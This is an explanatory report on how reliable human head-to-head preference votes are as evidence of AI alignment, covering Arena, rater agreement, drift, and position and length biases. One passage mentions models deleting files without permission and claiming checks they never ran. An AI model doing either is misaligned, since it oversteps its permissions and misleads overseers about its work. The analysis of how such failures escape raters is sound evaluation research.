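# How reliable are human pairwise preference judgments as evidence that one AI assistant is better aligned than another?

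## What does a head-to-head comparison record, and what is it taken to prove?

In a head-to-head comparison, a person sees answers from two AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, side by side and says which is better, or that neither is. Developers and buyers use these comparisons to rank assistants because many requests, such as those for a letter or advice, have no single correct answer to check against. The share of comparisons an assistant wins is its win rate. Many readers take a high win rate as a sign of quality, and some also take it as a sign that the assistant is better aligned, meaning roughly that it is honest, safe and on its user's side. Whether the votes support that second conclusion depends on how well they measure people's preferences and whether those preferences favor honest and safe assistants.

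The best-known public website for casting such votes is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched as Chatbot Arena in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models, the systems that underlie the assistants, using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Arena is also a business. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that it has sold evaluations to AI developers and other companies since September 2025. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

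### One vote on Arena

Suppose a visitor to Chatbot Arena has a sore back and asks whether it is all right to take ibuprofen while on lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. In their paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they let visitors write their own prompts because they wanted the questions people really bring.

The site picks two models and shows both answers without the models' names. In this invented case, Answer A is brisk. It states that ibuprofen and lisinopril are safe together because one treats pain and the other blood pressure, and it recommends taking 400 mg of ibuprofen with food. Answer B is longer and less certain. It warns that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and that the combination strains the kidneys in some people. It adds that much depends on the user's age and kidney health, which the assistant does not know, that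 paracetamol may be a better choice, and that a pharmacist could check.

Arena's *How It Works* gives visitors one criterion for choosing between two models' answers: which one "best fits your needs". Visitors vote for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and those who cannot decide may first send both models a follow-up message. In the votes that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes came after one question and one pair of answers.

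Arena shows the models' names only after the visitor votes. A visitor can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast with the names visible do not affect the ranking. Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, because an assistant that introduces itself is no longer anonymous. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the site draws a new pair for the next prompt after each vote, so the visitor's next vote usually compares different models.

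Each comparison records a conversation, a pair of models and one of four outcomes. The vote doesn't show why the visitor chose that outcome, whether they looked anything up, or how close the decision was. A vote for A is recorded the same way whether the visitor found A slightly tidier or found B useless.

### Paid raters and written criteria

Research teams and AI developers also run comparisons with paid raters, and they usually define in writing what counts as better. Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid studies, ran a large recent one, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). It paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 models. Participants chose their own topics, as on Arena, but had to keep the conversation going for at least three turns, and every message went to both models at once. An automatic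 monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same text repeatedly, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings.

Each participant then gave five verdicts, any of which could be a tie. Four were on criteria with written definitions: how well the model did the task and reasoned, how it communicated, how smoothly it adapted to the user, and how far its conduct was reliable, transparent, ethical and safe. The fifth was on the overall winner. Rankings depended on the question. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style, although the same people were judging the same conversations. A report that an assistant "won" is therefore incomplete unless it states the question the raters were answering.

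The response scale varies too. NVIDIA describes a comparison tool in which annotators see a driving clip, a question about it and two anonymous answers. They rate their preference on a five-point scale from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B, or they mark both answers as bad or skip the match. The scale records some of the strength of preference that a plain vote leaves out.

With written criteria, the study's designer defines "better" instead of the rater, which helps if the study is about something specific. Raters still need enough knowledge to apply the criteria. For example, raters told to put accuracy first may not know whether ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril.

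### Why compare at all?

Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because a large and changing crowd will not share a grading standard. One person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine. Comparing two answers cancels out much of that difference, since a harsh judge is harsh to both. It is also less work for the rater, who doesn't have to decide what a seven means before starting.

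A comparison doesn't show how good either answer is in absolute terms. One of two poor answers can still win, which is why the "both are bad" button matters, and an assistant can rise in a ranking because its rivals are weak. This limitation is tolerable when the question is which of two assistants is better aligned, but it would be serious if the question were whether either is safe enough to use.

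Petrova and colleagues trace the conversion of such choices into a scale to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 Law of Comparative Judgment. Thurstone supposed that a person's reaction to each thing they judge varies from moment to moment around an average, and that the person picks whichever thing produces the stronger reaction at the time. Choices therefore split nearly evenly when the two averages are close and approach unanimity as the gap between them grows. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing A over B is Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>)/σ), where μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub> are the two averages, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the reactions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 80 per cent of people choose A, then μ<sub>A</sub> is about 0.84σ above μ<sub>B</sub>. Arena's rankings use a similar model, Bradley-Terry, which also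 derives win probabilities from differences in strength.

Thurstone's method doesn't require an independent measurement, which made it attractive for things like attitudes that nobody can measure directly. For the same reason, the scale measures whatever the raters were responding to, and researchers can't tell from the calculation what that was.

Makers of food and drink used the idea commercially by giving tasters two unlabelled samples and asking which they preferred. Preference was what they wanted to measure, because it affected sales. A win in such a test shows that people like a soft drink, and nobody takes it as evidence that the drink is healthy.

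AI developers later began using the same judgement for training. Raters compare pairs of a model's answers, and the developer fits a second model (a reward model) to predict which answer people will prefer, then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly on that prediction. If raters favour confident answers, training can make the assistant favour them too, and a later test with similar raters will then record the change as an improvement.

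### A repeatable vote for the wrong answer

A win rate depends on how ties and joint rejections are counted. Suppose that in 100 comparisons A wins 45, B wins 30, 15 are ties and raters reject both answers in the other 10. If only decided votes count, A's win rate is 45 out of 75, or 60 per cent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a research version of Arena's votes, scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or a joint rejection as 0, which would give A 52.5 per cent. A win rate also depends on the opponent. Chiang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 Turbo won 68 per cent of its comparisons with an older GPT-4 and 90 per cent of those with Mistral 7B Instruct, a much smaller model.

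Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, whether with the same raters or different ones. Validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects the property it is used as evidence for. Validity depends on the purpose of the measurement, so a vote may be good evidence of what people like but poor evidence of anything else.

In this report, one assistant is better aligned than another if it is more honest, safer and more faithful to what the user and the public would want if fully informed. This applies to all of its behaviour, including behaviour the rater does not see. The definition is stricter than some common usage. Chiang and colleagues present their site as a way of evaluating "alignment with human preferences". If alignment meant only that, a high win rate would be alignment by definition, and there would be no need to ask whether it is good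 evidence.

Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about ibuprofen and 80 choose A, which is short and clear and tells them they can do what they were hoping to do. A week later, the same 80 choose A again. The vote is perfectly reliable, and it is a valid measure of preference because these people do prefer A. But A is false and could hurt someone, and most of the 80 would presumably switch to B if they knew about the risk to their kidneys. The vote is therefore misleading evidence about which answer is better aligned, and repeating it will produce the same error.

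Reliability still matters, because an effectively random vote cannot track alignment or anything else. According to classical test theory, the standard statistics of psychological measurement, if measurement errors are random, the correlation between a measure and any outside property cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A reliability of 0.64, for example, allows a correlation of at most 0.8. The theory sets no minimum correlation, and the ibuprofen vote falls far below the maximum despite having a reliability of 1.

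An invented pair proves only that preference and alignment can diverge. The evidence on how often they do is mixed. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between Arena's crowd and expert raters, which suggests that the crowd is responding to more than polish. Petrova and colleagues cite work by Hosking and colleagues (2024) in which human raters gave too little weight to factual errors and favoured assertive answers. These findings are compatible, because experts and laypeople can agree on most prompts, where the better answer is obvious, and disagree on the smaller number where the person asking cannot tell which is better. Arena users judge the responses to their own questions, which they often ask because they do not know the answer.

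### From a vote to a claim about alignment

Getting from a click to the statement that one assistant is better aligned takes four inferences, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Inference | What has to be true | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| From a vote to a stable preference | The rater would choose the same answer on another day, or with the two answers swapped | Repeated comparisons, random placement, control pairs from a single source |
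| From these raters' preferences to a population's | The raters resemble the people the claim is about | Known recruitment, weighting, margins of error |
| From a population's preference to quality | People like the answer for the things that make it good at its job | Checks against facts, working code, later outcomes |
| From quality to alignment | Good visible answers go with honest and safe conduct where no rater is looking | Direct tests of behaviour |

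People who cite win rates tend to differ in what they take them to prove. In January 2026 Arena wrote that AI labs trusted its platform as a "gold-standard" for real-world performance, which is a claim about quality. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, went further that June in *$100M in eight months*. By then people had cast more than 82 million votes across the whole platform, and Angelopoulos told voters that they were "guiding AI towards your values" and compared their participation to democracy, which is close to a claim about alignment.

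Inferring a stable preference, or the preferences of a population, from votes is largely a statistical problem. Random noise shrinks as votes accumulate. If votes are independent and evenly split, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ten percentage points at 100 votes and about one point at 10,000. But visitors to a public website choose whether to vote, so the margin of error applies only to the kind of people who take part. Deciding whose preferences should count is also a matter of judgement rather than statistics.

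More votes do not strengthen the other two inferences, from preference to quality and from quality to alignment. A million people voting on the ibuprofen answers would establish to within a tenth of a percentage point that four in five prefer the false one. How much this matters depends on the task, since being liked is most of what makes a birthday poem good but only a small part of what makes an answer about a drug interaction good. The inference from quality to alignment is weaker still, because alignment depends on more than the text on the screen. Arena now publishes separate rankings for factual accuracy and for alignment, and the failures it lists under alignment include deleting files without permission and claiming to have done checks that the model never performed. A rater who reads only the final message could prefer an assistant that did either.

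The inference from a vote to a stable preference is the easiest of the four to test, because it only requires the same rater to judge the same pair of answers again in a second session.

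## Do raters agree with one another, and with themselves a week later?

Few studies bring raters back to judge the same answers again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that in the widely used preference datasets the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Researchers more often show one pair of answers to several people and report how often they agree. That is easier to arrange, but the result is harder to interpret. When two raters disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things from an assistant. Differences between people cannot explain why a single rater reverses an earlier choice between the same two answers.

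### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Two people flipping coins would agree on half of all A-or-B choices, so 70 per cent agreement is only 20 points above chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement using the formula (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater kept their overall proportions of A and B but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. If both raters choose A half the time, p<sub>e</sub> is 0.5, and 70 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.4. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two raters.

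Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some ratings are missing, and on a graded scale it can count a gap of one step as a smaller disagreement than a gap of four. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of annotators picked the same answer in 72.1 per cent of cases, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421. When the annotators graded on a scale from 0 to 4, alpha for a single person's grade was 0.571, below the level that Krippendorff treats as reliable. The average grade of a panel was more reliable, scoring 0.802 on a related measure.

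Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one verdict is rare. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two annotators mark which uses of a stock phrase in research papers annoyed them. Of 989 readable passages, one annotator found 91 annoying and the other 66, but only 19 annoyed both. They gave the same verdict on 88 per cent of the passages. Two people who object that rarely would agree on about 85 per cent by chance, so kappa is only 0.18. Gwet's AC1, which rare verdicts affect less, is 0.86 for the same labels.

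In safety studies, a high rate of agreement between raters can be misleading because seriously harmful answers are usually rare. Two raters could agree on nearly every conversation without ever flagging the same one as harmful.

### What 70 per cent agreement implies

Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better and that each rater, working independently, picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. If raters agree on 70 per cent of pairs, each would be right about 82 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right about 91 per cent of the time.

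That encouraging reading of a moderate agreement figure depends on several assumptions. The equation has a second solution, p = 0.18, in which the raters are usually wrong. The ibuprofen example shows how this happens. If 80 per cent of people choose the false answer, two of them picked at random agree 68 per cent of the time, the same rate as if 80 per cent had chosen the true one.

The calculation also treats all pairs as equally hard. Suppose instead that four pairs in ten are obvious to everyone and that raters guess on the other six. Agreement is again 70 per cent (40 from the obvious pairs and 30 from matching guesses), but each rater now picks the better answer only 70 per cent of the time. Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls if the same confident tone misleads both raters.

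There may also be no better answer. If 82 per cent of people prefer a birthday poem with a joke and 18 per cent prefer one without, two random readers will agree on about 70 per cent of such pairs without either making an error. In that case, p measures how tastes are split in the population.

### Published figures, and why they don't line up

Early studies of chatbot comparisons reported that raters agreed about 60 to 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's InstructGPT study (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) used human comparisons to train a model to follow instructions. The labellers who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group of labellers agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), who collected comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, reported about 63 per cent agreement between crowdworkers and the company's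 own researchers. The MT-Bench study (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found 81 per cent agreement between humans when it counted only votes that named a winner, and 63 per cent when it included ties.

More recent figures fall in a similar range. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 pairs of long research reports, each judged by three experts. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and kappa ranged from 0.348 on the arts to 0.503 on law and regulation. Agreement was much lower in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, where the three raters averaged 57.6 per cent agreement when choosing between replies. The two raters who differed most in age and background agreed 49.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

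Expertise does not guarantee high agreement. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to compare outputs on 30 legal tasks. A model had written each output after being told to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers' choices matched the majority choice of the other lawyers in 66.2 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 61.8 to 70.7).

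That 66.2 per cent is unsuitable for the formula above because it compares one lawyer with a majority, whose choice is steadier than a single colleague's. The lawyers picked the output from the higher quality level 66.9 per cent of the time. If that rate held for every pair, two lawyers would agree on only about 56 per cent of pairs. The lawyers also mostly saw different texts, because Yang and colleagues generated 50 versions at each quality level for each task, so the 66.2 per cent reflects agreement about levels of quality more than about particular answers.

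Agreement also depends on how difficult the pairs are, which researchers partly control. Yang and colleagues tried ways of generating outputs that an AI judge could tell apart up to 90 per cent of the time, but chose a more ambiguous method so that the task would not be trivial. The same raters would presumably have agreed more on the easier pairs. A fall in agreement over the years could also simply mean that the leading assistants have become harder to tell apart.

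Individually unreliable votes can still produce a reliable ranking when pooled. When Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' comparisons within each task, the resulting order of the three quality levels had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for scores on detailed written criteria was only 0.150. The better outputs were also usually longer, so the lawyers may have been responding partly to length.

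### The same pair, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested whether people agree with their own earlier judgments of chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called that answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better.

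With so few people and comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Some of the changes may also have been moves to "about the same", which are milder than reversals. But if 68 per cent is roughly right, a good deal of the disagreement between raters could arise without any difference in values. Two people with identical preferences, each giving their usual verdict 80 per cent of the time, would agree on 68 per cent of pairs.

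Slight preferences therefore seem more likely than strong ones to change within days, and a plain A-or-B vote doesn't show which is which.

### Votes without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some responses are unstable because the rater never had a preference. They cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they held no opinion, then answered differently when asked again. They sort responses into four types:

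- a non-attitude, where the person has no view and answers because the task requires it;
- a constructed preference, which the person assembles on the spot from whatever stands out;
- a measurement artefact, where the person misread the answer or the task;
- a genuine preference, which may still be unsettled.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies, for cases where one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the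 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These proportions describe only the inconsistent repeats, since inclusion required a gap of 15 points, so they do not show that 57 per cent of all ratings lack a preference. It is also unclear how common inconsistency was. In the main results, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent, but in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 (55 per cent) were. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what anyone could plausibly have a preference about. They judged that nobody could have one about a greeting, and all 18 cases of generic small talk were classified as non-attitudes.

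The paper's best-known number comes from a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which annotators scored how harmful prompts were. When the researchers removed the more inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. But nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice. The researchers instead measured inconsistency by how widely a person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of that person's scores. Scores could also vary widely because someone carefully separated mild privacy questions from serious ones.

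The filter also changed how strict the panel was, because the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. In simulated panels of five, described in an appendix, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The appendix does not show how the 18.6 per cent follows from these counts. The result is decent evidence that verdicts about harm depend on which annotators a study keeps, but much weaker evidence that the discarded scores were noise.

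Both datasets contain ratings rather than comparisons, and comparisons avoid part of this problem. The person whose score for the Kanye West answer fell from 87 to 54 might have preferred it to another answer on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The concern is greatest when the answers are close in quality or the question is about values, as in many of the cases that matter for alignment.

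### What coin flips do to a win rate

If attentive raters prefer assistant A 70 per cent of the time, but 30 per cent of all votes are coin flips, A wins 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64 per cent of the votes. The coin flips shrink A's lead over an even split from 20 points to 14. They would not, on average, create a lead between equally popular assistants, although one could arise by chance in a small sample.

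The number of votes needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of the lead, so a drop from 20 points to 14 roughly doubles it. Differences in raters' attention also make win rates from different panels hard to compare, since 64 per cent from a distracted panel and 70 per cent from an attentive one could reflect the same preference.

Random guesses by raters can change which assistant wins if they are concentrated on certain prompts rather than spread evenly. In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, 80 are ordinary requests on which raters favour A by 55 per cent to 45. On the other 20, A gives a false answer and B a true one, and raters who knew the facts would choose A only 10 per cent of the time. With informed raters, A loses overall, winning 44 + 2 = 46 comparisons. If raters can't tell which answer is true and guess on those 20, A wins 44 + 10 = 54, because the guesses remove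 the evidence that favoured B, the more honest assistant.

### When the raters change

Rater drift is a change over time in the standard that a rater or panel applies to the same material. Tiredness is one cause. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from people who each labelled 200 photographs in a row. Average accuracy was 94.9 per cent, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. Attention checks did not reliably detect this decline. The researchers chose three of these 18 people to simulate, and two of the three had passed the checks.

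Raters' sensitivities can also change as they work. One annotator in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase over time. In the main study, that annotator found 11.5 per cent of its uses in recent papers annoying, compared with 17.9 per cent in a later set. Someone who compares hundreds of chatbot answers may similarly start to notice and resent habits that a newcomer would overlook.

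Raters' standards can rise as the technology improves. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the share averaged 17.1 per cent over the period. It rose in each of 14 pairs that visitors judged often both early and late, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

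The choice of winner was much steadier. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend, while joint rejections rose by about 14 points. That share had fallen by up to 9.4 points during 2023, when votes were few, before it levelled off. Still, the stability in 2024 supports win rates that count only decided votes, whereas scoring a joint rejection as a loss for both models would make an unchanged model appear to decline.

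A changing panel could produce the same pattern if later visitors were harder to please. Chen and colleagues found that newcomers' first votes were 1.25 points harsher for each month later they arrived, but also that returning visitors became 2.30 points harsher a month on the same pair of models. The identifiers follow network addresses, so some "returning visitors" may be different people. The dataset also omits the text of the prompts, so it does not rule out that visitors were asking harder questions, although the trend remained after controlling for language, topic and difficulty.

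Two kinds of control can separate most of these causes. A hidden repeat is a comparison that a rater has already judged and is given again without warning. A fixed control pair is a saved prompt with two saved answers that every batch of raters judges.

| Cause | Hidden repeats | Fixed control pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | More changes late in a session, in both directions | Result moves towards an even split late in sessions |
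| Learning | Changes mostly in one direction | Result moves as raters gain experience |
| Rising standards | More joint rejections the second time | More joint rejections, with a similar winner |
| Changing panel | Little change | Result moves when new raters join |

Zamaraeva and colleagues used hidden repeats to check whether annotators agreed with themselves. In each of two batches, they took 40 passages from early in each annotator's sequence, gave them new identifiers and mixed them into the remaining work. One annotator kept 61 of 80 labels (76 per cent) and the other kept 67 (84 per cent). Few of the changes were into or out of "annoying", so the repeats gave little sign of drift within a batch. The annotators were judging prose style, so the percentages are a poor guide to votes on assistants, but the same procedure would work unchanged for those votes.

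Repeated pairs can test for order effects as well as consistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Annotators also rated pairs of identical responses, and gave them the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. A preference study could include identical pairs too, since any consistent preference between them must come from something other than the responses themselves.

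The saved pairs matter because repeat judgments by one rater cannot show what happens when the panel changes. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports a study in which scientists rated the same human-written research idea in two waves, alongside ideas from an AI system. Their ratings of that idea shifted between waves. Without that idea as a comparison, the researchers could have mistaken the shift for a change in the AI's ideas. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on every batch, but acknowledges that if all the raters drift together, the result looks exactly like a change in the AI.

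To correct for shared drift, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's harshness from pairs that did not involve a given model, then subtracted it from that model's results. Across 18 models, this reduced the average monthly rise in joint rejections from 1.40 points to 0.19. They note that fixed prompts and answers would be a stricter control than fixed models, because fixed models still receive new questions.

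Raters' standards can drift over time, and mixing the order of work prevents some of the resulting error. If raters judge one assistant in May and another in October, any drift between those months becomes part of the measured difference between the assistants. Having raters judge both assistants throughout the study makes drift affect them about equally.

### Errors that raters share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could change what paid raters reward, for instance by making immediate emotional reassurance more attractive than measured advice. Because raters at one contractor share workloads, incentives and exposure to distressing material, many of them might shift in the same direction, an error that random order would not remove.

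The mathematical part of the argument is sound. The recorded preference is an average over the states raters were in when they voted. If those states shift votes in random directions, their effects cancel as votes accumulate, but a common state that always shifts votes the same way biases the average however many votes are collected. Suppose rested raters are evenly split between a reassuring answer and a measured one, strained raters choose the reassuring one 70 per cent of the time, and strained raters cast 40 per cent of the votes. The reassuring answer then wins 58 per cent of the votes.

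We don't know whether psychological strain shifts raters' preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of such a shift. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less from people who compare answers. They propose that a particular style of intense emotional validation in a model's replies is a sign of the bias, but this still needs testing, and a model could acquire that style in other ways. A repeat test might miss the effect, because a rater under the same strain in both sessions could make the same skewed judgment both times.

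## How far do position, length and formatting move the vote?

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer, or a drink, because of where or when it appears. It is a documented source of shared error, unlike psychological strain, which is only suspected. Food researchers were measuring the effects of serving order decades before anyone compared chatbots.

### Order effects in tasting

Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, had people in Ontario taste a short series of wines and pick a favourite. Every glass in a series held the same wine, so the wine itself gave them no reason to prefer one glass over another. Of the 32 people who tasted two glasses, about 70 per cent preferred the first, though a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from the low fifties to the mid-eighties. In series of two or three, the first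 glass had a larger advantage among people who knew more about wine.

When the products do differ, order can decide which one appears to win. In Hunt (1993), *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, Pepsi gets 73 per cent of the choices against Coke when people taste it first and 41 per cent when they taste it second. A researcher who used only one order would report a clear win for either Pepsi or Coke, depending on which was tasted first.

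The direction of position bias varies. In six tests of cakes and breakfast cereals that Hunt reviews, two-thirds of people chose whatever they had tried first. A much larger 1972 collection of 463 product tests found the first product ahead by at least two points in 31 per cent of tests, the second ahead in 36 per cent, and no difference in the rest. The collection did not report sample sizes, so some of those gaps may be due to chance. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) examined 136 tastings outside the laboratory, each of seven whiskies, and found that the last one did best. *First Is Best* (Carney and Banaji, 2012) found an advantage for the first of two consumer items presented in quick succession. A correction based on one setting could therefore increase the bias in another.

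Order seems to matter most when the products are hard to tell apart. Hunt describes a 1956 experiment with four pairs of whiskies, ranging from very different to identical. The preference for the first sample grew as the pairs became more alike. If people judge text the same way, position will most affect close contests between leading assistants, where a few points decide the ranking.

### Serving both orders

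The usual remedy for position bias is counterbalancing, which means presenting each pair in both orders. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (1983), an international standard for paired tests, requires that the orders AB and BA appear equally often and that the organiser assign them to assessors at random.

Suppose assistant A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons when raters see it first and 50 per cent when they see it second. If A appears first half the time, its overall win rate is 55 per cent. If A appears first 80 per cent of the time, its win rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 per cent, and the three-point increase comes entirely from how often A appears first.

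With many votes, tossing a coin before each comparison to decide which assistant's answer appears first works almost as well as showing each assistant first exactly half the time. Over 1,000 comparisons, A would typically appear first between 48 and 52 per cent of the time, which in this example moves its win rate by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

Counterbalancing stops position from favouring either assistant, but raters still respond to position. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer splits their votes evenly between the assistants, which shrinks the leading assistant's margin just as random votes would. Hunt makes a similar point about taste tests, where order effects can obscure true preference even when they are balanced.

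Tasters also face carryover, in which one sample changes the experience of the next. Balancing the serving order reduces its influence on the comparison between products, according to *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*. Reading one answer may similarly affect how a rater reads the next. In the ibuprofen example, a rater who reads the warning about kidneys first will probably notice that the other answer leaves it out, while a rater who starts with the brisk answer may feel reassured and skim the warning. The order then affects what the rater knows when voting, so it is worth reporting the results for each order separately as well as their average.

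### Do people favour one side of the screen?

Taste tests are an imperfect guide here because a rater can reread two answers on a screen, whereas a taster has to remember the first sip. But raters are more likely to skim long answers, and they may give more attention to the one they read first.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined three datasets of human votes and had three AI models judge the same 27,734 pairs. Humans preferred the response labelled B almost exactly half the time. The AI judges, which saw B second, preferred it in 52.1, 53.1 and, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.2 per cent of cases. The human figure is not evidence that people lack position bias, because the researchers assigned the labels at random after people had voted. It would have been near 50 per cent even if every voter had always chosen the left-hand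 answer.

In *FiRE*, a study of machine translation, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of two translations and found that AI judges changed more than 30 per cent of their verdicts on particular criteria. They did not try this on their human annotators, who might remember the sentences or their own earlier choices. A rater who recalled choosing the second translation could pick it again for consistency, which would make the result harder to interpret.

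Memory is a problem only when the same person judges both orders. To estimate the average bias, a researcher can randomly assign people to see AB or BA and count how often each position wins. Comparison sites already have this data if they record which model appeared on which side. To measure an individual rater's bias, a researcher can leave a long delay between the two orders, as in the study of response similarity described earlier.

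Individual raters can have a position bias even when votes split evenly between left and right. If half the raters choose the left answer 60 per cent of the time when the two are equally good, and the other half choose the right answer 60 per cent of the time, the total is even although every rater is biased. Giving raters pairs of answers sampled from the same source can expose this. A rater with no position bias who judged 40 such pairs would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of choosing either side 30 or more times. Balancing the order within each rater's comparisons prevents someone with a strong position bias from seeing one assistant mostly on their favoured side.

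### Lawyers and the longer document

Swapping the sides on which two answers appear does not control for length, because length is part of the answer itself. If one assistant writes 600 words and the other writes 400, the 600-word answer is still the longer one after the swap.

Length bias is a tendency to favour a longer answer beyond what its content warrants. It is difficult to measure because the effect of length has to be separated from that of content. In Yang and colleagues' study of 51 lawyers, the output from the higher quality level was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons, so lawyers who simply picked the longer document would have appeared to be excellent judges of quality.

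The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons based on pairs they had already judged. For each pair, the researchers kept the "excellent" output and had the model write the weaker one again, making it longer than the excellent output by about as much as it had previously been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new target was 1,800. The excellent outputs had won 70.3 per cent of the original comparisons, but they won 43.7 per cent against the longer versions.

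To estimate how much of the original lead went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. Call the length effect L and everything else Q, both in percentage points:

- before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66 per cent. With lengths equal, the excellent outputs would have won about 57 per cent of comparisons.

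The 66 per cent estimate is uncertain, because the study's confidence interval runs from roughly 44 to 94 per cent and does not allow for dependence among comparisons on the same task. In the original data, the lawyers surprisingly chose the better output about as often when the gap in length was smallest (64.0 per cent) as when it was largest (65.7 per cent), with slightly higher figures in between. They may have responded to which document was longer, but not much to how large the difference was.

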